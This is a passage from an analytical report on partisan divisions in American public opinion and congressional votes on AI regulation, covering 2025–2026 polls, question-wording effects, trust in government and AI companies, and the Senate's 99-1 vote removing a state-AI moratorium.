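| Companies should keep building powerful AI for its potential benefits | 28% | 40% | −12 |

Harris voters preferred a pause by 30 points and Trump voters by 4, but the 4-point lead is too small to be reliable in a group of perhaps 600 or 700 people. Many Trump voters evidently believe AI might destroy humanity and still want companies to keep building it.

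Concern about China is part of the reason for the partisan divide on AI regulation. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's own summary that Americans are split on whether it is acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, and that Trump's voters in particular also want to keep a lead over other countries.

Politico's *Poll* (2026), published in May, found Trump's voters split over whether the benefits of AI outweigh the risks. Only 13% of them wanted the federal government to stay out and let the market decide, while about three in four wanted either strict regulations or broad principles for companies to follow.

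A poll from April had similar results. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most voters preferred stricter rules even at the risk of ceding the lead in AI to China. Republicans were clearly more resistant than Democrats, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it, despite that risk. Republican support was probably stronger here because stricter rules would restrict the industry less than a pause would.

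An older survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked voters the same question about AI policy before and after having them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader. Support for policies to develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%, while 50% still preferred limits. Some of that rise may reflect people noticing what the questioner wanted to hear, and outside a survey people usually hear more than one side's argument. Still, 14 points is a large effect for a single reminder, and a politician who raises China whenever AI comes up could plausibly have some influence on opinion.

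### The slowdown dispute of September 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Landymore reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed the idea. An Anthropic researcher had just quit and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Trump played down the alarm and argued that the United States had to beat China, according to Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026).

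Trump's message to his party's voters that a slowdown would help China was the sort of elite cue that can divide the parties, but several facts made it less clear. The people asking for a slowdown ran AI companies, and one of them, Musk, had been among Trump's most prominent supporters in 2024. Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, and the progressive senator Bernie Sanders were both calling for federal action on AI. At the end of the month, Trump said that several major developers had agreed to follow safety principles voluntarily, including independent audits, although the agreements set out no consequences for breaking them. In experiments by Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus, cues were strongest when the parties were both far apart and internally united, and the parties did not appear to meet those conditions on AI.

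Many Republicans also did not know Trump's position, so they could not adopt it. Although 69% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown, fewer than half of Republicans said that Trump most prioritized innovation in *Trump and AI*, a poll conducted on September 15 and 16, in the middle of the dispute. Among Republicans, 42% said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% weren't sure. Among Democrats, 63% said innovation.

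Testing whether the dispute moved opinion requires the same question before and after September, with results by party. No published series quite provides that, but several come close:

- **Reuters/Ipsos, August and September.** The share of adults who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% to 39%, the highest since the question began in March. Lange reports the change for the whole public, and with a margin of 3 points on each poll it could be chance.
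- **Quinnipiac, March and September.** On whether AI will do more good or harm in people's daily lives, Quinnipiac University Poll found little change among adults as a whole.
- **Politico, May and September.** Both polls reported results for Trump voters, but on different questions.
- **Annenberg, spring and summer.** These have identical wording and figures by party, but the second survey ended on July 19. They are a good baseline for measuring any later change.

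The most comparable polls on regulation are Annenberg's from July and Reuters/Ipsos's from October, after the dispute. In July, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In October, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). The polls cannot establish a trend because their questions differ and Reuters/Ipsos reported on registered voters rather than all adults, but they provide no evidence that Republicans had turned against regulation.

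In contrast, only 54% of Republicans in the late-September AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast. Both results could be right, because many voters may have accepted Trump's argument against slowing down while still wanting rules for AI companies. In the October poll, a third of Republicans said his administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough.

### How wording and sponsors affect the gap

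In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a Washington group that favors stronger regulation of AI, asked 1,007 likely voters about government review of AI models, using several wordings. It published all the wordings and the results by party in its *AI Crosstabs* (2026). Which party was more supportive depended on the wording.

| What respondents supported or chose | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
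|---|---|---|---|
| Government experts testing advanced models before release | 56% | 65% | −9 |
| A formal safety review that White House officials were considering | 64% | 66% | −2 |
| Government-led rather than company-led safety standards | 67% | 61% | +6 |
| Required rather than voluntary government review | 70% | 62% | +8 |
| More safety review rather than a focus on AI opportunity | 74% | 62% | +12 |
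| Formal review, like that for new drugs, rather than light-touch oversight | 76% | 64% | +12 |

Republican support stayed between 61% and 66%, while Democratic support ranged over 20 points, probably because some Democrats hesitated to give Trump's administration another power. In this sample, 94% of Democrats disapproved of his performance as president. The first question described the federal government's work with AI companies on testing and critics' fear that the government would gain too much influence over private firms. The second mentioned White House officials. The last mentioned only unnamed "officials" and compared AI review with the approval of new medicines.

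With samples of 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans, each gap has a margin of error of 9 or 10 points, so the −9 alone doesn't prove that Republicans supported testing more than Democrats did. When the institute grouped people by 2024 vote, 60% of Harris voters and 61% of Trump voters supported testing. But the 21-point difference between the first and last gaps is more than chance would produce. The questions also differed in other ways, including the alternative they offered, so the poll can't show how much of that difference came from mentioning the federal government.

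The last question received the most attention. *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, a USA TODAY story in the Star-Telegram, cited its 76% and 64% as evidence of bipartisan support for tighter regulation. The story says respondents "would support" a formal review process, but they had chosen it over an alternative in which government relied mostly on companies to test their own models and stepped in after problems occurred. Some might have preferred something in between.

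Support for a proposal can depend as much on the alternative offered as on the proposal itself. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), mandatory safety standards beat no AI-specific rules by 78% to 8%, and beat a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. The standards option was described as stopping AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control. The no-rules option placed all responsibility on users, a position that few opponents of regulation would defend in those terms.

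Agreement rises further when the question leaves out objections. In July, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89% of adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, compared with the 65% who chose required government review in the institute's poll. Calling the review "independent" also avoids the question of whose government would do it. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in an autumn Harvard/Harris poll wanted a "bipartisan government agency" to regulate AI, wording that goes further by ruling out control by either party.

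Support this high also limits how large a partisan gap can be. If the parties are the same size, there are no independents, and 89% of everyone agrees, then support in one party can't be below 78% even if the other is unanimous, so the gap can't exceed 22 points. At 65% overall support, the gap could be as large as 70 points. A small gap on a question that nearly everyone answers the same way is therefore weak evidence that the parties would agree on an actual bill.

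However, mentioning a drawback doesn't always reduce support. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Many people already think AI is moving too fast, so they hardly see a slowdown as a drawback. More people see falling behind China as one, especially Republicans.

An advocacy group has an interest in these choices. In the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an allied lobbying group, cited the polling as a reason for Congress to pass AI legislation. A sponsor can get a helpful result without falsifying anything, by choosing the options and which answer goes in the press release. However, the institute attached the strongest objection to most of its proposals, which probably lowered support, and it published the results that fit its message less well.

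The institute's headline figure for Republicans is also close to the findings of pollsters with no stake in the outcome. In the institute's poll, 64% of Republicans chose formal review, while 61% supported stricter regulation in the Reuters/Ipsos poll and 58% said the government had done too little in the Annenberg poll. The gaps between the parties were +12, +19 and +22, respectively, but the institute's margin of error is about 9 points, so its gap may not really be smaller than the one Reuters/Ipsos found.

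## Trust in government, AI companies and the two parties

Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2024, under Joe Biden, and again in February 2026, under Donald Trump, how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Between the two surveys, Democrats replaced Republicans as the more skeptical party. The table, from Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), shows the percentages with not too much confidence or none, and includes a similar question about companies.

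| Little or no confidence in | Democrats, 2024 → 2026 | Republicans, 2024 → 2026 | Partisan gap | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 54% → 74% | 70% → 61% | −16 → +13 | 62% → 67% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% → 65% | 60% → 53% | −1 → +12 | 59% → 59% |

The partisan gap in trust in government moved by 29 points in roughly two years, while a shift of about that size on climate change took a decade. But the president was Biden in 2024 and Trump in 2026, so a Republican could have become more confident in the government without changing their views about AI.

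As a rough calculation, suppose the gap is a lasting difference between the parties plus an effect of who is president, that this effect is equally strong under either party, and that nothing else changed between the two years. The lasting difference is then the average of the two readings, (−16 + 13)/2, or −1.5 points, and the presidency moves the gap 14.5 points in either direction. On those assumptions, Democrats and Republicans would be about equally doubtful that government can regulate AI if not for their feelings about the president, which account for nearly all of the gap in either year.

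The Trump administration also favored deregulation, which gave Democrats who wanted stricter rules a reason to lose confidence beyond disliking Trump. That may be why Democrats moved 20 points and Republicans only 9, but two surveys aren't enough to separate dislike of Trump from dislike of his AI policy. Most Republicans still lacked confidence even with their own party in power, which suggests a more general distrust of government.

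Pew separately asked 3,605 adults in March 2025 whether they trusted the United States, the European Union and China to regulate AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop report that only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States, while 54% trusted the EU. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and 33% trusted the EU. Democrats therefore did not doubt government regulation of AI in general. Their trust in the EU might reflect its stricter AI law, or simply a warmer view of Europe. Large majorities of both parties distrusted China, including 73% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans.

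This question was about "the U.S." rather than the U.S. government, and it had different answer options, so its results and those of the confidence question shouldn't be read as a trend. These differences may explain why 54% of Republicans expressed trust in 2025 while 61% lacked confidence a year later.

### AI companies

The change of president can't explain the new partisan gap in trust in AI companies as directly as it can explain views of government, because control of the companies didn't change. Overall distrust of the companies stayed at 59%, while Democrats became more distrustful and Republicans less. Opinion on global warming followed the same pattern between 2008 and 2026. The difference is that most people in both parties still lack confidence in AI companies.

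*National AI Toplines* (2025), a November poll by the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, found a wider gap, with 78% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans distrusting AI companies to give safety enough priority. Among Republicans, 18% trusted the companies and 24% weren't sure. Because the poll came from an advocacy group and asked specifically about safety, the 20-point gap isn't directly comparable with Pew's.

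The same poll asked 2,257 likely voters whether they worried more about too much government regulation or too little, first for AI and then for business in general. On business in general, 65% of Democrats worried more about too little regulation, while 61% of Republicans worried more about too much. On AI, 71% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans worried more about too little. Many Republicans evidently didn't apply their usual view of regulation to AI companies, at least in late 2025.

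Ratings of individual companies suggest that politics outside AI affects how people see them. The Axios Harris Poll 100, published in May 2026, ranks the reputations of highly visible companies in the United States. Harris has usually chosen the 100 companies by asking one group of Americans which companies stand out for a good or bad reputation. It has then asked a second group to rate the companies they know on qualities such as trust, ethics, and products and services, and combined the ratings into a score out of 100.

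According to Axios, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The partisan gaps for Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X also widened. Anthropic's gap was 1 point. Anthropic ranked 15th overall, and OpenAI ranked 68th.

The 12-point gap in OpenAI's Harris score and Pew's 12-point gap on companies measure different things. Pew's is a difference between two percentages of people, while Harris's is a difference between two average scores. A party's average can fall by several points because many people become slightly less impressed, even if no one moves from trust to distrust. The score also includes qualities that have little to do with risk, so someone can rate OpenAI highly for its products and still think it careless.

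Anthropic and OpenAI make similar products, so a general Republican liking for AI should have helped both. But their relations with the administration were very different. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let its technology be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That dispute could have lowered Anthropic's standing among Republicans, raised it among Democrats, or both.

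Anthropic first appeared in the ranking in 2026, so there is no earlier score to compare with its 1-point gap. The gap is also imprecise. If about 120 people from each party rated a company, and their scores had a standard deviation of 20, the margin of error on the gap would be about 5 points. OpenAI's 12-point gap would clearly exceed that, but Anthropic's true gap could be several points in either direction.

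John Gerzema, chief executive of The Harris Poll, told Axios that Big Tech had leaned left in the poll for a decade and that the AI companies, except Anthropic, had now shifted to the right. Axios suggested that Trump's embrace of AI may have reassured some Republicans. In the poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year. The Washington Times overstated the divide when it wrote that Democrats had almost no favorable view of AI companies.

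Republicans don't like everyone who runs an AI company, either. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), Elon Musk's net rating (favorable minus unfavorable opinions) in October was +31 among Republicans and −20 among all adults. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg scored −12 among Republicans and −26 overall. 65% of people were unfamiliar with Sam Altman of OpenAI and 83% with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, so most voters can't be taking cues from either man.

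### Which party voters trust on AI

Headlines about two polls in September 2026 gave different parties the advantage on AI. On September 15, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on the issue and 40% trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error. A week later, Rasmussen Reports published *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, based on a survey of 1,074 likely voters. Rasmussen called the Democratic advantage significant but gave no party figures in its public summary.

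Much of the disagreement among polls comparing the parties on AI comes from the answers they offer. NBC News (2026) asked which party would do a better job of dealing with AI, or whether both were about the same, and told voters they could say that neither would do a good job. YouGov's *Party Handling of Issues* (2026) offered "both about the same" and "not sure". The AP-NORC poll that Labow reports let people say that neither party could be trusted to do a good job.

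Other pollsters made it harder for respondents to avoid choosing a party. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) recorded "no difference" only when voters volunteered it. Balara reports that when Fox News asked which party would handle AI better, nearly everyone named one. Navigator Research, a progressive pollster, compared trust in Democrats with trust in "Trump and Republicans".

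The table gives the results in order. The last column leaves out everyone who didn't name a party.

| Poll (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | No party named | Democratic share of those naming a party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, February–March | 19% | 20% | 61% | 49% |
| Fox News, April | 51% | 46% | 3% | 53% |
| YouGov, June | 17% | 17% | 66% | 50% |
| New York Times/Siena, September | 40% | 42% | 18% | 49% |
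| AP-NORC, late September | 23% | 21% | 56% | 52% |
| Quinnipiac, late September | 42% | 29% | 29% | 59% |
| Navigator Research, October | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |

NBC and Fox each interviewed about 1,000 registered voters, but 39% named a party in NBC's poll and 97% did in Fox's. Public opinion can't have changed that much in the seven weeks between the polls. Most of the additional people who named a party in Fox's poll probably had no firm view of the parties on AI and picked one because the question asked them to.

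NBC also offered "neither" as an answer on other issues, and few voters chose it, which suggests that those who chose it on AI were not simply avoiding the question. On the economy, the parties tied at 40% each and only 12% said neither would do a good job, compared with 33% on AI. Navigator found a similar contrast: the share who trusted neither side or didn't know was 44% on AI, 26% on jobs and the economy, and 20% on immigration. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda et al., 2026) reports that 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy.

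People who have to choose between the parties may default to the one they usually support. In the Fox poll, 84% of Republicans named their own party on AI. When YouGov offered other answers in December 2025, only 41% of Democrats said their party did a better job on AI, compared with 89% on democracy, according to YouGov's *The issues that Democrats and Republicans want their parties to focus on*. The 84% and 41% figures are for different parties, so the comparison is rough, but party loyalty on AI seems much weaker when people can easily avoid picking a party.

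The age pattern in the Times/Siena poll fits this explanation, because the age groups leaned the same way on AI as they did on candidates for Congress, though more strongly. Democrats led on AI by 32 points among voters under 30, and Republicans led by 15 among those aged 45 to 64. In July, Daniller and colleagues had found that voters under 30 preferred Democratic candidates for Congress by 47% to 24%, while those aged 50 to 64 preferred Republicans by 44% to 39%.

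But party preference cannot explain the overall result. Democrats led on every other issue in the Times/Siena poll, by 7 points on the economy and immigration, 8 on the cost of living and 10 on the deficit. If voters were just repeating their general preference, Democrats should have led on AI too. They did lead on AI in Quinnipiac's poll two weeks later, by 13 points, almost the same as their 12-point lead on which party should control the House.

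The slowdown dispute may have helped Democrats. The Times/Siena results came out just as the dispute was becoming a major story, and Rasmussen, Quinnipiac and Navigator all found a Democratic lead afterwards. However, AP-NORC found the parties nearly level in the last week of September. Each pollster also asked a different question, and Navigator's mentioned Trump, which may have reduced support for Republicans because only a third of adults approved of his handling of AI.

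YouGov's earlier surveys show a better trend because they used the same question. The 2025 figures come from its *Party Handling of Issues* (2025) for July and from its September and December surveys.

| YouGov survey | Democrats | Republicans | Both about the same | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 18% | 18% | 30% | 34% |
| September 2025 | 15% | 22% | 29% | 35% |
| December 2025 | 18% | 20% | 30% | 33% |
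| June 2026 | 17% | 17% | 32% | 34% |

The Republican lead of 7 points in September 2025 had disappeared by the following June, but the change could be chance. A lead compares two answers from the same sample, so its margin of error needs a different formula from the gap between two parties' supporters:

margin = 1.96 × √( deff × [a + b − (a − b)²]/n )

In this formula, a and b are the shares naming each party, and n is the number of people asked. YouGov's June poll had 1,086 respondents and a published margin of error of 4.4 points, which implies a design effect of about 2.2. With both parties at 17%, the margin of error on the lead is 1.96 × √(2.2 × 0.34/1,086), or about 5 points. If the September survey was about as precise, the lead had to change by more than 7 points to be distinguishable from sampling error.

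The share of people in YouGov's polls who saw no difference between the parties on AI or weren't sure hardly changed, from 64% in July 2025 to 66% in June 2026. If either party were gaining ownership of the issue, it should have won some of these people over. In the 1960 survey on fair treatment for Black Americans, 55.9% saw no difference between the parties. YouGov's figure is somewhat higher, but it also includes people who weren't sure.

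### Naming Trump and Harris

Questions that name politicians produce much larger partisan gaps. In the mid-September poll *Trump and AI*, 86% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI policy. That 68-point gap is close to the 72-point gap in disapproval of his performance as president. Democrats' answers on AI policy seem largely to reflect their opinion of Trump.

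Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to extend their overall view of Trump to his handling of AI. While 77% of Republicans approved of his performance overall, only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 42% weren't sure. Pew found a similar difference in confidence in government, where Democrats moved about twice as far as Republicans after Trump returned to office. Many Republicans could still come to support or oppose his AI policy as they learn what it is.

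The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a gap almost as large in February and March 2026, when it asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump on eight issues, including AI regulation. The table shows the percentages who thought she would have done better.

| Issue | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping middle-class families | 88% | 9% | +79 |
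| Health care | 88% | 12% | +76 |
| Immigration | 85% | 9% | +76 |
| Inflation | 84% | 8% | +76 |
| The economy | 84% | 9% | +75 |
| The situation in Venezuela | 83% | 9% | +74 |
| Lowering prescription drug costs | 75% | 9% | +66 |
| Regulating AI | 73% | 8% | +65 |

AI had the smallest partisan gap of the eight issues, but it was still larger than the 56-point gap on whether the federal government is doing too little about climate change. In the same Annenberg survey, the gap was only 24 points on whether government had done too little to regulate AI, so the larger gap alone doesn't show that AI is one of the most partisan issues in the country.

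People answering the Harris question were comparing two candidates whom most of them had recently voted for or against. Few can have known what Harris would have done about AI, but only 1% said they didn't know. The 74-point gap on Venezuela suggests people didn't need detailed knowledge of a policy to answer. General feeling about Trump and Harris probably produces a gap of about 65 points even on an issue that voters don't associate with either party.

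The gap on AI was about 10 points smaller than on most issues because more people thought the candidates would have performed about the same. On AI, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans chose that answer, compared with 7% and 6% on immigration. An NBC poll from the same weeks asked about the parties without naming Trump or Harris, and 61% of voters chose neither party.

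## The Senate's 99-1 vote to strip the moratorium, July 2025

Carmines and Stimson expected politicians to divide over an issue before voters do, so Congress could have been divided on AI even though many voters saw no difference between the parties. The best-known federal vote on AI is the Senate's 99-1 vote on July 1, 2025 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Six weeks earlier, the House had passed the same bill, with the ban in it, almost exactly along party lines, so the Senate vote alone may overstate how much the parties agreed.

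### A ban on state laws in a budget bill

The House Energy and Commerce Committee released its part of the bill on May 11. Section 43201 paired plans to modernize federal computer systems using commercial AI with a ten-year moratorium on state AI policy, according to Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025). The final House text covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that the House also exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties. States could still pass laws that promoted the use of AI.

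Committee chairman Brett Guthrie said the language came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and members of the bipartisan House AI task force, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce passes AI moratorium text despite mounting state opposition* (2025). Obernolte argued that regulating interstate commerce was Congress's job and that a pause would help small companies rather than Big Tech. He also cited support from Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who reportedly liked the idea but wanted a shorter pause. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, replied that consumers expected Congress to rein in tech companies, "not to give them blanket immunity".

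Democrats then tried to remove the moratorium. Frank Pallone of New Jersey offered an amendment in committee, which failed 24 to 29, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025). That document gives only totals, but the committee had 24 Democrats, and Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, describes their opposition as united. One of them, Scott Peters of California, thought some federal preemption of state AI laws might be appropriate but objected to ten years of it. Luz Rivas, another California Democrat, tried again before the bill reached the floor, but the House Rules Committee rejected the attempt.

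The full House therefore voted on the whole bill, which also dealt with taxes, health care, energy and border security. It passed 215 to 214 early on May 22. The House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of May 21, 2025* (2025) records 215 Republicans in favor, two against and one voting "present", and all 212 voting Democrats against.

### Broadband money and a two-day compromise

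The bill used a procedure called reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget measure with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most legislation needs. The Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions from these bills if they don't have a real effect on federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, got around the rule by tying the moratorium to federal broadband and AI grants, so that a state accepting the money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws.

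Insurance Journal (2025) reported that an earlier version of that condition would have restricted access to a $42 billion broadband fund, while a late-June revision applied only to a new $500 million fund. Opponents argued that states would still risk their share of the larger fund, and the tie to grants backfired, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). On June 27, the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, allowed the narrower version to stay in the bill.

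By then several Republicans openly opposed the moratorium. The Texas Tribune (2025) named Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee among the fiercest opponents. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general also objected, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium, for now*.

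On June 29, Blackburn and Cruz announced a compromise, and Blackburn dropped her plan to offer an amendment removing the moratorium. Their text, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), shortened the moratorium to five years. It also exempted generally applicable laws, such as those on child online safety and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness, as long as they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The moratorium would still have suspended state laws written specifically for AI, such as a testing requirement for frontier models, in any state that took the new money.

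Blackburn at first said she was pleased with the change, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Blackburn, Cruz reach AI pause deal* (2025). Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, called the compromise a giveaway to tech companies and argued that it would undermine thousands of lawsuits over harm to children online. Blackburn withdrew from the deal on Monday night, saying the language could let Big Tech keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*.

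Cruz told the Senate a few hours later that the compromise "would have passed easily" and that President Trump had called it terrific. He then acknowledged that many colleagues would prefer not to vote on it, and withdrew it. He suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, and shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1 the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 to 1.

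### The vote by party

Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only no vote. He had just announced his retirement, which he said gave him "pure freedom to call balls and strikes", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. In *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, attributed the vote to a practice of opposing every amendment. This is consistent with the Congressional Record, which shows that Tillis also voted against the Republicans' own closing amendment later that morning, and then against the bill. His vote is therefore not good evidence of a considered defense of the moratorium.

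All 47 members of the Democratic caucus, including the independents Bernie Sanders and Angus King, voted to remove the moratorium, as did 52 of 53 Republicans (98.1%). On the index of party likeness, where 100 means no difference between the parties, the vote scores 100 − (100 − 98.1) = 98.1. The House vote to pass the bill scores 100 − 99.1 = 0.9, because 99.1% of Republicans who voted yes or no were in favor and no Democrats were.

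| Vote in 2025 | Democrats, yes–no | Republicans, yes–no | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| House committee: remove the moratorium, May | 24–0 | 0–29 | 0 |
| House: pass the budget bill, May 22 | 0–212 | 215–2 | 0.9 |
| Senate: remove the moratorium, July 1 | 47–0 | 52–1 | 98.1 |
| Senate: extend wind and solar tax credits, July 1 | 47–0 | 0–53 | 0 |
| Senate: pass the budget bill, July 1 | 0–47 | 50–3 | 5.7 |

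The House and Senate results differed in large part because the two chambers were voting on different things. The Senate amendment concerned only the moratorium, while a House Republican who disliked the moratorium had to weigh it against the rest of Trump's main legislative program. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia voted for the bill and later said she hadn't known the moratorium was in it. She objected to the moratorium on federalism grounds, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). The likeness score was still only 5.7 when the Senate passed the bill without the moratorium, so a score near zero on a bill like this is almost no evidence of how the parties differ on AI.

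But the type of vote can't fully explain the result, because the House committee also voted on the moratorium alone and split entirely along party lines. The committee voted when the provision was a few days old and part of a package the committee's chairman wanted to keep intact. By July 1, Republican governors had objected, the grants had become an issue, and Cruz had stopped defending the text. The chambers also have different members, so the two votes can't show how many Republicans changed their minds.

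On the next roll call, about tax credits for wind and solar power, every Democrat voted against every Republican, so the 99-1 vote did not simply reflect a general mood of agreement that night.

### What the senators thought they were doing

Supporters of regulation saw the vote as a rebuke to the industry. The Seattle Medium's *Senate removes AI regulation moratorium* quotes Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, who called it a "clear message" that Congress wouldn't sell out children and communities to enrich "Big Tech billionaires". Cantwell was more measured, saying in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that the Senate had agreed that "we can't just run over good state consumer protection laws". She added that the vote left room for a national framework.

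Republicans who fought the moratorium usually talked about state laws and the people they protect. Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) describes Blackburn's main motives as defending Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers from unauthorized AI copies of their voice and image, and children's online safety, which she had worked on for years. On the floor she said the Senate had "proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology" and that the states were the ones protecting children and entertainers. Some other Republicans also felt their states had valuable AI laws, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). The Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, argued that the moratorium would undo state protections against the misuse of AI.

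These motives are narrower than a general wish to regulate AI companies. Blackburn was willing for about a day to accept a five-year pause with exceptions, and she said Congress should pass federal laws on children's safety and privacy before blocking state laws. She could therefore support preemption later, and Democrats such as Peters might also accept a different version.

The dangers of frontier AI had even less to do with the vote. Mowshowitz, who worries a great deal about those dangers, wrote that opponents of the moratorium had hardly mentioned catastrophic risk in public. In the short floor exchange before the vote, Blackburn spoke about children, privacy and artists, and Cruz about China and "woke AI". Some Democrats had raised AI's dangers more broadly. Jeff Merkley of Oregon, for example, complained in a June 3 speech, printed in the Congressional Record's *AI Civil Rights Act*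 (2025), that the House had put a blanket ban in the bill instead of a plan for the technology's risks.

Other senators may have accepted preemption but objected to putting it in this bill. Because the moratorium was tied to grants, a senator from a rural state could see it as a threat to internet access back home. The bill was also an odd place for a major decision about technology, and Merkley pointed out that the ban was nearly 300 pages into the House text. Yet supporters had chosen reconciliation because it gave them their best chance. In Axios' *New push for national AI rules likely after state ban fails* (2025), Alix Fraser of the advocacy group Issue One called it "the best possibility for something this bad to get through". If the choice of bill had been the main objection, preemption should have passed more easily in a separate one, but the House, the Senate and factions within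 the White House were still arguing over it a year later, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026).

### How close it was before the margin became 99-1

The strongest reason to doubt that the 99-1 margin showed consensus is that most Republicans may have joined a side that had already won. Mowshowitz quotes Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst who had supported the moratorium, saying that Republican leaders arranged the vote to reunite their senators before final passage. Chilson said they had aimed for 100-0, partly to signal "that this wasn't the real count", and called the outcome "a really close win" for the opponents. Chilson had an obvious reason to make a defeat look narrow, but Mowshowitz, who was glad the moratorium failed, believed his account.

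Other evidence supports it. After the compromise broke down, a congressional reporter whom Mowshowitz quotes counted three likely Republican votes against the moratorium and wrote that Cruz would have to prevent any more or find a Democratic partner. Mike Davis, a conservative activist opposing the moratorium, replied that there were more than three. An Associated Press story, which Broadband Breakfast republished as *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), said the moratorium had seemed on its way to passing until conservative opposition wore down its support. Tina Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, in The Verge, reported that Republicans had enough votes even without Hawley and Paul.

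If all 47 Democrats had voted to remove the moratorium, a single Republican vote could have decided the outcome. With three Republicans joining them, the vote would have been 50-50. An amendment fails on a tie unless the vice president votes for it, and JD Vance presumably wouldn't have, so the moratorium would have survived. A fourth Republican would have made the vote 51-49 and removed it. The likeness score would then have been 7.5, because 4 of 53 Republicans, or 7.5%, would have voted yes.

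| Republicans voting to remove the moratorium | Result | Likeness |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50–50, moratorium stays | 5.7 |
| 4 | 51–49, moratorium removed | 7.5 |
| 5 | 52–48, moratorium removed | 9.4 |
| 52 (actual) | 99–1, moratorium removed | 98.1 |

A reasonable guess is that at least five Republicans would have voted to remove the moratorium if their votes had decided its fate. Susan Collins of Maine cosponsored the amendment, and the four Republicans whom The Texas Tribune named were already opposed. Nobody knows how many others would have joined them. The likeness score would have been 9 with a total of 5 Republicans and 47 with a total of 25.

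Republican leaders had good reason to end the argument quickly. They passed the whole bill later that day only because Vance broke a 50-50 tie, so losing one more senator would have defeated it. Once the moratorium lacked the votes to survive, they had little to lose by telling members to vote for Blackburn's amendment.

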